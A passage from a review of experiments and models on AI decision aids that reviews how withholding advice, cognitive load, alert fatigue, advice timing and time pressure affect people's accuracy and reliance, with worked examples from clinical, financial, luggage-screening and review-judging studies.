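Correct predictions helped less because participants often already had the right answer. Without any message, they agreed with the AI on about 70% of the images it had classified correctly but only 45% of those it had got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more answers. Predictions also had more influence when people were unsure, shifting 11.6% of low-confidence answers towards the AI, compared with 4.5% of high-confidence ones.

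Bondi and colleagues think the notice helped because people concluded that the image was difficult and concentrated harder. The clinicians also found patients harder to assess after a deferral, but their accuracy did not improve. This may be because looking longer can reveal a distant antelope, but thinking longer may not make a blurred X-ray and an ambiguous blood test any clearer.

The studies differ in other ways that could explain the opposite results. In the camera-trap study, the AI withheld its whole answer, so no displayed score could compete for attention, and the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task. The study also reported only accuracy, on a set with equal numbers of images with and without animals. If the notice had made people more inclined to answer "no animal", they would have missed more animals but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy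 might have barely changed. The participants could therefore have had the same bias that appeared in the clinicians' diagnoses.

Two conservation experts who took the same survey also did better when they saw the deferral notice, but the four messages affected each expert differently. The researchers doubt that their specific results will hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

What people might infer from a notice depends partly on its wording. "The model defers to you" could suggest that the doctor knows best, that the case is hard, or that the tool found nothing worth reporting. In their finance experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues used the notice "No advice available." and told participants that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial. A participant might therefore think that her own answer was already good enough. None of these messages gives the reason advice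 was withheld in a particular case.

A mild explanation may have no effect. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three experiments in which people searched for cancers with a computer aid. In the first, telling them beforehand about the aid's drawbacks did not affect over-reliance. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance in the second experiment and in the third, where cancers were rarer. The study concerned aids that give wrong output, so it is only indirect evidence about abstention, but it suggests that a single multiple-choice question before the first patient is a weak safeguard.

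A hospital could repeat the warning where the doctor needs it, with a notice such as "Heart failure not assessed because the X-ray is blurred. This does not make it less likely." None of the experiments described here tested such a notice. It might prevent missed diagnoses, or it might lead doctors to give diuretics to patients with healthy hearts, so a test would have to count both kinds of error.

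### When the advice is worth its cost

Advice can lower accuracy on the unreliable parts of a case and still be worth having if it helps enough with the reliable parts. Let *g* be the number of percentage points by which advice raises treatment accuracy on the 107 reliable predictions. On the other 28, partial advice costs 62 − 55 = 7 points and full advice costs 62 − 50 = 12. Advice therefore breaks even when

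- partial advice: 107*g* = 28 × 7, or *g* ≈ 1.8
- full advice: 107*g* = 28 × 12, or *g* ≈ 3.1

The measured gains were about 7 points for partial advice and 5 for full advice, so both exceed the threshold. Over all 135 predictions, treatment accuracy comes to 73.1% with no advice, 74.6% with full advice and 77.2% with partial advice. If *g* were the same for both, partial advice would still lead full advice by one point.

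The calculation assumes that the 135 predictions represent the patients a hospital would see, that every error is equally bad and that the estimates are exact. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If the true loss from partial advice on the unreliable parts were 14 points instead of 7, its break-even would double to 3.7, and if there were no loss, any gain on the reliable parts would be enough. The measured gains on the reliable parts are also uncertain, although both differed significantly from zero.

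The share of unreliable predictions, which was 21% in this experiment, matters as much as the size of the loss. If the losses and gains per prediction stayed the same, full advice would become worse than no advice once the unreliable share passed 29%, while partial advice would not become worse until the share reached 50%.

With 62% accuracy on the withheld predictions and 91% on the rest, a standard simulation would yield 85% overall, almost eight points more than the 77.2% above. Only about 1.5 of those points come from ignoring how people react when a prediction is withheld, and the other six or so come from ignoring how much they discount good scores. Simulations of human behaviour are still used. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, published in 2026, represents clinicians by rules. Under one rule, they accept every prediction for elderly or severely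 ill patients and 20% of predictions for other patients.

The experiment's filter was also unrealistically good. Suppose a more realistic one hid another 25 correct predictions, so that about half of what it withheld was correct. Clinicians would lose the AI's help on those 25 cases, and if the notice lowered their accuracy there by the same seven points, they would get 76 − 7 = 69% right. Overall accuracy with partial advice would fall from 77.2% to 74.6%, the same as with full advice. The case for withholding therefore depends heavily on the filter hiding few correct predictions.

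All these comparisons treat a missed condition and a needless treatment as equally serious. Weighting them differently requires knowing how many conditions were present. The figures for the more common answer suggest that the condition was present for about 14 of the 28 unreliable predictions and, if "absent" was the more common answer overall, for about 29 of the 107 reliable ones. On the reliable predictions, clinicians without advice left 15% of present conditions untreated and treated 23% of absent ones. These rates were 13% and 17% with full advice, and 11% and 16% with partial advice. Combining them with the rates for the unreliable predictions gives the following totals.

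| For 135 judgements | No advice | Full advice | Partial advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed treatments missed | 8.7 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Needless treatments | 23.5 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Total cost if a miss counts once | 32.2 | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| Total cost if a miss counts 5 times | 67.0 | 68.5 | 63.6 |
| Total cost if a miss counts 20 times | 197.3 | 211.2 | 199.6 |

The error totals imply slightly higher accuracy than the earlier calculation because the researchers estimated accuracy and the two error rates with separate statistical models. The ranking is the same when both errors count equally, but it changes as misses are given more weight. Giving no advice becomes better than giving full advice when a miss is about three times as bad as a needless treatment, and better than giving partial advice when a miss is about 14 times as bad. Partial advice is better than full advice at every weight because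 it produces fewer errors of both kinds.

The threshold of 14 is sensitive to small changes because it depends on a difference of less than half a missed treatment per 135 judgements. It also depends on the reduction in misses from 15% to 11% when people received partial advice on the reliable predictions, which was not statistically significant. If partial advice prevented no misses on those predictions, a hospital would do better with no advice if it considered a miss more than about 3.5 times as bad as a needless treatment.

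## What withholding does to cognitive load

Counting errors can show which policy leads to better decisions, but it doesn't measure how much effort those decisions take. Even advice that is accurate and easy to read can create work by giving the doctor a reason to examine something she would otherwise have dismissed.

### When accurate advice adds work

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, describe this effect with a mathematical model. A person must answer yes or no, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. She can examine the evidence as closely as she likes before answering, but attention has a price. Her uncertainty is the entropy of her belief,

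H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

where μ is the probability she gives to "yes". Entropy is zero when she is certain and highest when she is at 50%. She pays λ for each unit of entropy she expects to remove by looking.

Boyacı and colleagues prove that looking is worthwhile only if μ lies between two limits:

- lower limit = 1 ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)
- upper limit = e^(1/λ) ÷ (e^(1/λ) + 1)

If λ is 1, the limits are 26.9% and 73.1%. She answers "no" at once if her belief starts below the lower limit, and "yes" at once if it starts above the upper one. If it starts between them, she looks until it reaches either limit, then stops because becoming any surer isn't worth the effort. When she stops, she is right 73.1% of the time.

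Suppose the doctor thinks her patient has a 20% chance of heart failure. With λ at 1, she answers "no" without looking. She is right about 80% of such patients but misses every case of heart failure. Now suppose an AI reads a blood test for her. In the model, the AI is always right about the part of the evidence it reads, and taking in its result requires no effort. A negative result rules out heart failure, and a positive one raises the chance to 50%. For the average chance to stay at 20%, 60% of the patients must test negative. She is as unsure as she can be about the other 40%, so she examines their hearts.

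The table shows the model's predictions for her and for a doctor who has the same patients but finds attention less effortful (λ = 0.3). Errors are given as shares of all patients, and effort is on the same scale as the value of a right answer.

| | λ = 0.3, no AI | λ = 0.3, with AI | λ = 1, no AI | λ = 1, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 96.6% | 98.6% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Heart failure missed | 2.8% | 0.7% | 20.0% | 5.4% |
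| Healthy hearts treated | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Cost of effort | 0.105 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.044 |

The doctor with λ = 0.3 would have examined every heart anyway, so the AI cuts her effort by 38% by settling most cases. But it gives the doctor with λ = 1 work she would not otherwise have done. In this example, the AI starts to add effort when λ passes about 0.51. Time pressure raises λ, so the AI gives the hurried doctor more to think about. The extra effort does not keep growing with λ, and is only 0.024 at λ = 2 because she looks less closely at everything.

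Boyacı and colleagues prove that a fully trusted machine never lowers accuracy in this model, even after subtracting a penalty for effort, so the gain in accuracy at least makes up for any extra effort. Misses never increase, but false positives can, because a doctor who always answered "no" before now sometimes answers "yes" and is sometimes wrong.

The title of ESMT Berlin's 2023 press release about the research, *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too*, is broader than the result. If the doctor starts at 50% and a positive result takes her to 80%, she doesn't need to look, whichever result she gets. With λ at 1, the AI reduces her effort from 0.111 to zero. Advice saves effort when it settles the question, as it does here, but adds effort when it makes a person less sure than she was.

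Boyacı and colleagues also extend the model to a person who only partly trusts the machine, and so moves only part of the way towards the belief its result would justify. Take a doctor who is 80% sure of heart failure and would treat it without examining the heart. If she fully trusts a negative result, her belief falls to zero and she withholds the diuretics, also without an examination. If she half trusts it, her belief falls to 40% and she has to examine the heart. Half-trusted advice can therefore require more effort than trusted advice or no advice. It can also lead her to miss more cases, since without the AI she would have treated every such patient. This version is probably closer to a real hospital, because people discount most advice to some degree.

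If the only aim were to save effort, then under the model a confidence filter would be the better choice. Confident scores tend to push a doctor past one of the limits, while doubtful ones tend to leave her between them. An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides some evidence that people respond this way. Participants put in less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. They also gave the predictions too little weight, which the paper attributes partly to overconfidence in their own information.

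But a lighter load can be bad for the patient, since it can mean that the doctor has stopped looking at the evidence. If the hospital hid the blood test result from the doctor with λ = 1, her effort would fall by 0.044 and her accuracy would fall from 89% to 80%.

### Withholding financial advice

The model leaves out the effort of reading advice and comparing it with one's own opinion. Wolczynski and colleagues designed their finance experiment around that effort. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from 455, after excluding those who failed attention checks or misunderstood whether their AI would always give advice.

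Each person made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. Every problem had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. The researchers randomly assigned 213 people to an AI that always advised and 242 to one that sometimes abstained. The groups had different experiences only in the middle of the experiment:

- In decisions 1 and 2, the AI confirmed good choices and corrected poor ones for everyone.
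- In decisions 3 to 6, the abstaining AI gave no advice on two decisions picked at random. On two random decisions, the other AI recommended a good option that the person had not chosen.
- In decisions 7 and 8, both AIs always recommended a good option that the person had not chosen. The researchers counted how often people switched to it.

Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. At the end, they rated how mentally demanding the tasks had been. The researchers called the 115 participants who had rated their own financial skills most highly "experts" and compared them with the other 340.

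| | Self-rated experts, always advised | Self-rated experts, some advice withheld | Others, always advised | Others, some advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Final recommendations accepted | 38% | 53% | 73% | 68% |

Withholding advice reduced burden by about a fifth among self-rated experts and left it unchanged among everyone else. The two groups' responses to withholding differed significantly in both burden (p = 0.024) and acceptance (p = 0.016). The five-point fall in acceptance among the others could be due to chance.

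Acceptance rose by 15 points among the self-rated experts, who made up a quarter of the sample, and fell by 5 points among the rest, so the average barely changed. A hospital that tested an abstaining tool on all its doctors together might therefore conclude that abstention made no difference.

Confidence in one's own skill seems to matter more here than skill itself. When Wolczynski and colleagues replaced self-rated expertise with how often people's first answers were good, they found no sign that abstention affected better and worse decision-makers differently. A hospital therefore could not assume that its most accurate doctors would be the ones whose cognitive load falls when a tool withholds advice.

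The limited-attention model may explain why withholding the recommendation reduced experts' cognitive load. Someone who is sure of her choice has no more thinking to do unless the AI recommends something else. Someone who is already unsure has more to gain from a recommendation, so the model predicts that withholding it would increase her load. It didn't, perhaps because the effort of dealing with the advice roughly cancelled out the help it gave.

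The judge-advisor procedure also made withholding more likely to reduce cognitive load. Participants had already chosen an answer, so withholding the recommendation only spared them from reconsidering it. A doctor who reads the scores before deciding would lose help with making the decision.

The withheld advice was also unusually dispensable. On the first two decisions, before the groups' experiences diverged, about 75% of people's initial choices were good, so most of the withheld recommendations would have suggested replacing one good option with another. Withholding a needed correction might reduce cognitive load less, or people might never notice what they had been spared.

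### Did lower burden make people more receptive?

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice wears experts down and that abstention prevents this. To see when acceptance changed, they examined decisions where self-rated experts had first chosen a poor option. Before the two AIs began to behave differently, experts accepted 61% of corrections from the abstaining AI and 57% from the other. Afterwards, they accepted 67% and 41%. This 26-point gap was statistically significant, but the fall from 57% to 41% was not quite (p = 0.082). Abstention therefore seems to have preserved experts' willingness to take advice more than it increased it. An exploratory analysis also found that abstention had a more positive effect on the accuracy of experts' final answers than on that of other participants' answers.

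The evidence that burden caused the change in acceptance is much weaker. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They estimated how much withholding advice lowered burden and how strongly lower burden was associated with acceptance. From these, they estimated that reduced burden raised experts' acceptance by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), only about a sixth of the total 15-point increase.

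Relief from burden leaves about 13 of the experts' 15 points unexplained. Wolczynski and colleagues nonetheless write that it accounts for the effect, and their analysis found almost no direct effect of withholding once burden was included. But they assumed that any direct effect was the same for experts and everyone else. Acceptance rose in one group and fell in the other, so a single estimate for both would be near zero whatever the cause.

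People also rated their burden after the last two decisions, so accepting the advice could have affected how burdened they felt, rather than the other way around. An expert who had found reasons to reject two recommendations might well remember the session as more tiring than one who had accepted both. The researchers acknowledge that their results are consistent with their explanation but do not demonstrate it.

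The study tested several alternative explanations. Abstention did not make experts more confident in the AI's recommendations, as it might have if they had valued rarer advice more, and it did not change their confidence in their own answers. Among experts who always received advice, those who had encountered more disagreement were no less likely to accept the final recommendations. These results make some of the explanations less likely, but the groups were small, and whether experts accepted advice cannot show what made the tasks feel demanding.

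The AI in this experiment never gave wrong advice and withheld recommendations at random, so the relief cannot have come from being spared errors. This helped isolate people's reaction to abstention, but it doesn't show how much more relief people would get from a filter that hides bad advice, which may take longer to reject than good advice takes to accept. Noti and Chen found that people also responded more positively to advice when their learned policy decided when to give it. That policy selected advice for usefulness, so the quality of the advice may have been the reason.

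Because the AI withheld whole recommendations, the relief may also be greater than a doctor would get from a tool that hides one of three scores. No group worked without an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether working with an AI that sometimes abstains is more or less demanding than working without one.

### Recommendations with and without supporting information

Some systems could show their analysis and withhold only the conclusion. To test how this affects workload, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had 142 students choose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for a series of military missions. The vehicles differed in speed, fuel use and how easy they were to detect. The importance of each quality varied by mission, and obstacles such as traffic changed the figures.

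Every student completed 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without. One group of students saw only the basic data, a second also saw bar charts of the scores the system had calculated, and a third saw the charts with the working behind each score. The recommendation was right on 82.5% of missions. The students had been right on 86% during training, when they worked alone.

Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and cut the average time for a correct choice from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds. They had no significant overall effect on workload, which the students rated on the NASA-TLX after each set of 60 missions. So when the system withheld its recommendation, students reported about as much effort and did slightly worse. They might have kept their effort at a level they found acceptable and let their performance vary, but the questionnaire could also have missed a small change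 in workload.

The time saved came almost entirely from students who had charts. They took 17.0 seconds to make a correct choice with a recommendation and 18.9 seconds without one. Based on the published averages, students without charts took about 14 seconds either way. The difference in time saved between the two groups was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with students using the recommendation to cut short their study of the charts.

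The amount of supporting information had a clearer effect on workload. Students who saw the scores without the working rated their workload at 59.3 out of 100, while those who also saw the working rated it at 52.9 and made correct choices about four seconds faster. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the simple symbols that made the fuller display easy to read. After each mission, students also had to judge whether the system's information was accurate, and those who couldn't see the working probably had to redo the calculation to check it. If so, hiding part of an output can add work when the person needs that part to check the rest.

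Students with only the basic data rated their workload at 51.3, but this rating isn't directly comparable with those of the other two groups. After each mission, these students waited three seconds while the other groups judged the accuracy of the information, and that extra task could have raised the other groups' ratings.

Charts significantly increased workload only when there was no recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues think students examined the charts more closely when they had to reach a conclusion themselves. Consistent with this, students judged the accuracy of the system's information correctly on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. This difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much. The charts improved students' choice of vehicle only when they came with a recommendation.

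This arrangement differs from abstention because students knew that a whole set of missions would come without recommendations, so they never had to interpret an unexpected notice about a single case. The clinicians in the hospital experiment did see such notices, and they rated their patients as slightly harder to assess.

### Alert fatigue

The vehicle experiment lasted two and a half hours, and the finance experiment about fifteen minutes. Professionals may use an adviser for years, so small burdens have time to accumulate. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after receiving too many, especially unnecessary ones. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) describes a driver whose car warns of possible collisions every time she parks in her own garage. She learns to ignore the warnings and may then miss one that matters.

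The medical evidence comes from software that shows doctors reminders and warnings while they order treatment. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues as evidence that clinicians accept substantially fewer recommendations when they receive a large number of them. They also cite experiments on safety warnings in which people complied less when they faced other mental demands.

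Doctors may ignore warnings because they don't have the capacity to evaluate them all, or because they have learned that most contain nothing new. A low acceptance rate is consistent with both explanations, and a doctor who dismisses every warning with one click may be under very little load. Removing almost any of the warnings should help an overloaded doctor, but for one who has stopped expecting anything useful, the system needs to remove the repeated and irrelevant ones so that the rest are worth reading. Filtering only by confidence would not do this, because a system can have high confidence in a fact the doctor already knows.

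In the field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, the hospital radiologists who gave up on their AI's output faced a different problem. The study examined how professionals deal with opaque AI, and opacity makes disagreements harder to resolve. If a radiologist sees a shadow that the AI didn't flag, the output doesn't explain the omission, so she has to re-examine the image and may still not know whether her reading or the AI's output is correct.

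Partial advice would help those radiologists if the outputs that took up their time were ones a filter could identify as doubtful. It would help less if the AI was confidently wrong, or right for reasons they couldn't see. One of the three departments kept using its tool, so the burden was not inevitable. A field study can describe why people disengaged, but it can't measure how much effort they would have saved if the tool had shown less.

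### Switching advice off

People can also control how much advice they get by turning the AI off. To study when people do this, Mayer and Steyvers (2025), in *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, built what they call a deliberately annoying assistant. In their experiment, 198 people watched moving grids and judged which column was producing the most black squares. The 40 trials covered four levels of difficulty, ordered either from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

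Some participants had no AI, some could ask it for help, and the rest had an assistant that interrupted them. Depending on the group, this assistant appeared on every trial, on a random half or on the hardest half. It was right 80% of the time. Each interruption prevented people from answering for six seconds, and they had to wait about six more if they wanted to see the assistant's advice.

People were more likely to switch the assistant off when it had appeared often in recent trials, and more likely to switch it back on when the trials were difficult. They used its advice too much on easier trials and too little on harder ones. Every group with AI gave fewer correct answers per minute than the group without it, although people could have beaten that group by using the assistant well.

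These results show that the drawbacks of interruptions can outweigh the benefits of the advice, but they do not show that mental effort was the drawback. The assistant made people wait, and someone might turn it off just to finish sooner. A score that appears on the screen immediately would not cause this delay, although the doctor would still spend time reading it.

The timing of advice also affects whether people keep using an assistant. *Please Don't Turn Me Off* (Mayer, 2026) reports an experiment in which the assistant intervened on every trial, on a random subset, or on a subset chosen to complement people's abilities. Participants could turn it off or on at any time. Advice that seemed irrelevant could prompt them to turn it off, and they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped.

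If a doctor turns the hospital tool off because its heart failure scores waste her time, she also loses the reliable pneumonia and COPD scores. She may then have no advice in cases where she needs it. Withholding the heart failure scores could prevent this, provided she doesn't find the notices equally irritating.

Steyvers and Mayer simulated this trade-off with an adviser that plans ahead. Their simulated user alternates between familiar tasks, which she always gets right alone, and unfamiliar ones, which she gets right 30% of the time. The AI is never wrong, and her engagement is the probability that she follows its advice. Each piece of advice she didn't need cuts her engagement by 30%. When advice saves her from a mistake, or she makes a mistake without following any advice, her engagement rises by 30% of the gap between its current level and its maximum.

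Under these rules, five unnecessary pieces of advice in a row reduce engagement from 100% to 17%, and ten reduce it to 3%. The AI cannot observe engagement directly, so it estimates engagement from the user's successes and failures. It then decides whether to advise by weighing the immediate benefit against the effect on later decisions. In a run of 100 tasks that switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20, users were right 91% of the time with this policy, 85% when the AI always advised and 77% when it never did. Under this policy, the AI gave no advice during the familiar tasks, which kept the user's attention available for the unfamiliar ones.

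The advantage of selective advice depends on how well people manage without help. In further simulations, always advising was the best policy when users got 70% or 80% of familiar tasks right, because the benefit of preventing mistakes outweighed the attention that advice used up. Selective advice did better when users got 90% right.

Steyvers and Mayer built these reactions into the simulation and did not test them on people. The simulated user learns after every task whether she was right and whether she would have been right alone, so she can recognise unnecessary advice and regain interest after a mistake. A doctor who doesn't learn how her patient fared cannot do either. She might tire of advice she needs because it seems to add nothing, and after turning it off, she would not see the mistakes that would prompt her to turn it back on.

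## What time pressure changes

Even if the doctor keeps the tool switched on, she may not have time to check what it displays. Under a deadline, checking one score leaves her less time for the others. The deadline also makes her own judgement less accurate, because she sees less of the evidence.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formula for when it is rational to accept advice without working out the answer. Like the limited-attention model, it treats effort as a price. A person accepts the advice if

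P(AI right) ≥ P(human right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

where λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose the doctor alone is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 70% of the time, and the reward and penalty add up to 1. If effort costs 0.05, she accepts only advice that is at least 75% likely to be right, so she judges the case herself. If a deadline raises the cost to 0.15, the minimum drops to 65% and she accepts the AI's answer, although her own would be right more often. If the reward and penalty then double, the minimum rises to 72.5% and she goes back to judging for herself. The formula predicts that people rely on advice more when time is short and less when the stakes are high.

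Experiments disagree on whether time pressure makes people rely more on AI, although some researchers treat the effect as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, validates a new measure of reliance by checking whether it gives higher scores to 20 people with one hour for a coding task than to 20 people with four hours. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study with 28 participants, found a small increase in reliance. Participants gave the AI's estimates an average weight of 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. At those weights, a participant whose own estimate was 20 points from the AI's would move 10.8 points toward it under time pressure, instead of 9.6. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports nearly the same weights, apparently from the same experiment, and almost no change in how confident participants felt. Other experiments have found larger increases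 in reliance, no change, or decreases.

### Searching luggage in a few seconds

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each one. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of either high or low reliability. The aid's advice appeared before the inspection in one experiment, and between the inspection and the final decision in the other.

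| Effect of having 4.5 seconds instead of 9 | Advice before inspection | Advice after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | Worse performance | Worse performance |
| People with either aid | Worse performance | No loss |

The order may matter because someone who has already inspected the bag knows how sure she is of her answer. She can keep it if she is confident and take the aid's answer if she ran out of time. If the advice comes first, she doesn't yet know whether she will need it. The order may also matter because the time limit applied only to the inspection, so people who got the advice afterward could reconsider without a deadline. A doctor who has to do everything in ninety seconds would not have that advantage.

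Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. A likely reason is that people discount good advice. When a deadline makes people less accurate, they lose more accuracy than necessary if they don't give the aid more weight.

A later experiment shows how large that loss can be. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices 5 or 10 seconds to search each image for a gun or knife. For half the images, participants first saw the verdict of an aid that was right 85% of the time. They could see only the part of the image under a small window they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much they searched.

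| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | Aid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 83.7% | 85% |
| Sensitivity | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.59 |
| Best possible sensitivity with the aid | 3.8 | 3.2 | |

Participants' figures combine images with and without the aid because the aid had no significant effect on sensitivity at either speed. The last row is a rough calculation that assumes participants and the aid made independent errors. With ten seconds, participants were better than the aid and had little reason to defer to it. With five seconds, they were clearly less sensitive than the aid but showed no sign of relying on it more.

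The shorter limit raised the rate of missed threats by 9.4 percentage points and the rate of false alarms by 4.0. Misses rose more partly because running out of time counted as answering "no threat". Similarly, a doctor who runs out of time before considering heart failure leaves it untreated. A deadline could therefore add to the missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found when the AI withheld a score.

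Participants under more time pressure moved the window faster and, when an image contained no threat, gave up after uncovering less of it. They also depended more on habit. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the threats were in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, participants were 4.8 points more accurate when the threat was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, but with ten seconds the location made no difference.

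An aid can sometimes protect people from the effects of a deadline even when its advice is not held back until the end. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched for letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone but not of people with a highly reliable aid. Participants searched less when they had the aid and when they had less time, apparently because they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Even with the aid, they did worse than the aid alone at both levels of time pressure.

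Time pressure can also improve performance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task. Participants with less time depended more on the aid, which helped when it was highly reliable and hurt when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes another experiment from 2009 in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have alone. People under time pressure followed it and did as well or better. The later study found that this benefit was greater for targets that were hard to find.

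Rieger and colleagues suggest that their result differed because the deadlines in earlier studies were much tighter and the aid in their study was only moderately reliable. Their participants could still get 84% of images right in five seconds, so they had their own judgment to rely on. Someone who barely has time to look has little basis for questioning the aid's answer, and will do better by following it if the aid is much more accurate than a guess.

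### Whichever answer comes first

A deadline can also increase or decrease reliance on AI advice, depending on when the advice arrives. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start of each task. They were more likely to move far enough away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, and those with more time for the final decision followed the AI more often.

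Both results make sense if changing an answer takes time. Under a deadline, people tend to keep the answer they started with, which was the AI's in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment and their own in the other.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders directly. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules shown on the screen. The best medicine scored 1, an inferior but acceptable one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations scored 0.70 on average, and each came with a short reason.

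In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's recommendation before answering, and one saw it after giving a first answer. For a fourth group, the system picked one of these three arrangements at random for each puzzle. To add time pressure, about half of the participants were shown a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, though they could go over the 60 seconds.

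| | No AI | AI before | AI after | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no timer | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Score, timer | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Seconds per puzzle, no timer | 86 | 76 | 79 | 76 |
| Seconds per puzzle, timer | 44 | 41 | 55 | 54 |
| Poor advice followed, no timer | | 41% | 36% | 50% |
| Poor advice followed, timer | | 59% | 44% | 44% |

Without a timer, the three groups with AI did not differ significantly in score, speed or over-reliance. With a timer, people who saw the recommendation first were about 14 seconds faster than those who saw it second. They also followed more recommendations that were wrong or inferior, but their scores were not significantly lower. This is possible because 60% of the recommendations were the best answer, and people who follow advice more readily also follow more of the good advice.

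Dividing the average score by the average time gives a rough measure of output. With the timer, people earned about 1.08 points a minute with the recommendation first, 0.83 with it second, and 0.70 with no AI. Showing the recommendation first is therefore better for someone with many small decisions to get through. A doctor with one patient benefits less from the time saved unless she uses it on another part of the same case.

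In an earlier version of the experiment, 159 people worked both with and without a timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they kept working quickly without it. If doctors do the same, habits from a busy shift could carry over into a quiet one.

### People who habitually over-rely

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed poor advice. People who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted who would over-rely, so a system would probably have to infer this from how someone works.

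People who over-relied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while those who over-relied more did not outscore both. This is partly true by definition, since following poor advice lowers the score. But the pattern was similar when the researchers grouped people by how much they over-relied in the first half of the session and measured their scores in the second.

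For over-reliers with a timer, the better order depended on how hard the puzzle was. On easy puzzles, seeing the recommendation first saved time without clearly reducing accuracy. On hard ones, they averaged 70% when they gave their own answer first and 55% when they saw the recommendation first. The other participants did about as well on hard puzzles with either order and were faster when the recommendation came first. These comparisons were exploratory and used only the random-mix group, so the 15-point gain comes from about two dozen people.

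Showing the recommendation second takes longer, which is a problem if the deadline is strict. In the random-mix group with a timer, puzzles took 66 seconds when the recommendation came second and 43 when it came first. A hospital could ask doctors who over-rely on the AI to commit to a view first only on difficult scores, but an extra 23 seconds would still use about a quarter of their ninety seconds.

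### More explanation in less time

Explanations are supposed to help people spot bad advice, but people need time to read them. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested this with a task in which participants managed uncrewed vehicles. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which vehicle to send on a mission. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

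A more transparent display, which revealed more about the basis of the advice, improved accuracy and increased trust. People with 12 seconds could still benefit from it, but it did not reduce the harm that time pressure did to accuracy.

Explanations also failed to protect people in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024). The 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw highlighted words or a written explanation. The AI was wrong about half the reviews. In one set of eight reviews, participants earned a bonus only for correct decisions made within 30 seconds.

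The time limit reduced accuracy slightly. Participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a limit, so they rushed more than they had to. Haduong and Smith conclude that the pressure made people rely on the AI more. But in the groups with explanations, people under time pressure were less likely both to accept correct advice and to resist wrong advice. If they had relied on the AI more, they should have accepted more correct advice. It seems more likely that they became worse at telling good advice from bad, although time pressure had no statistically significant effect on either kind of reliance.

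### Higher stakes under a deadline

The formula predicts that people do more of the work themselves when the stakes are higher. Haduong and Smith tested this with another set of eight reviews, with a loss of $0.80 for each wrong answer. Participants spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. People usually get only about 55% of these reviews right, so extra effort may not have been able to help much.

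Holstein and colleagues used money to encourage independent work under a deadline. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants could accept the AI's answer or choose one themselves, which took longer. One group earned the same reward for every right answer. A second earned half that reward plus a bonus for choosing a right answer themselves. A third also earned half the reward, but could earn a larger bonus only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

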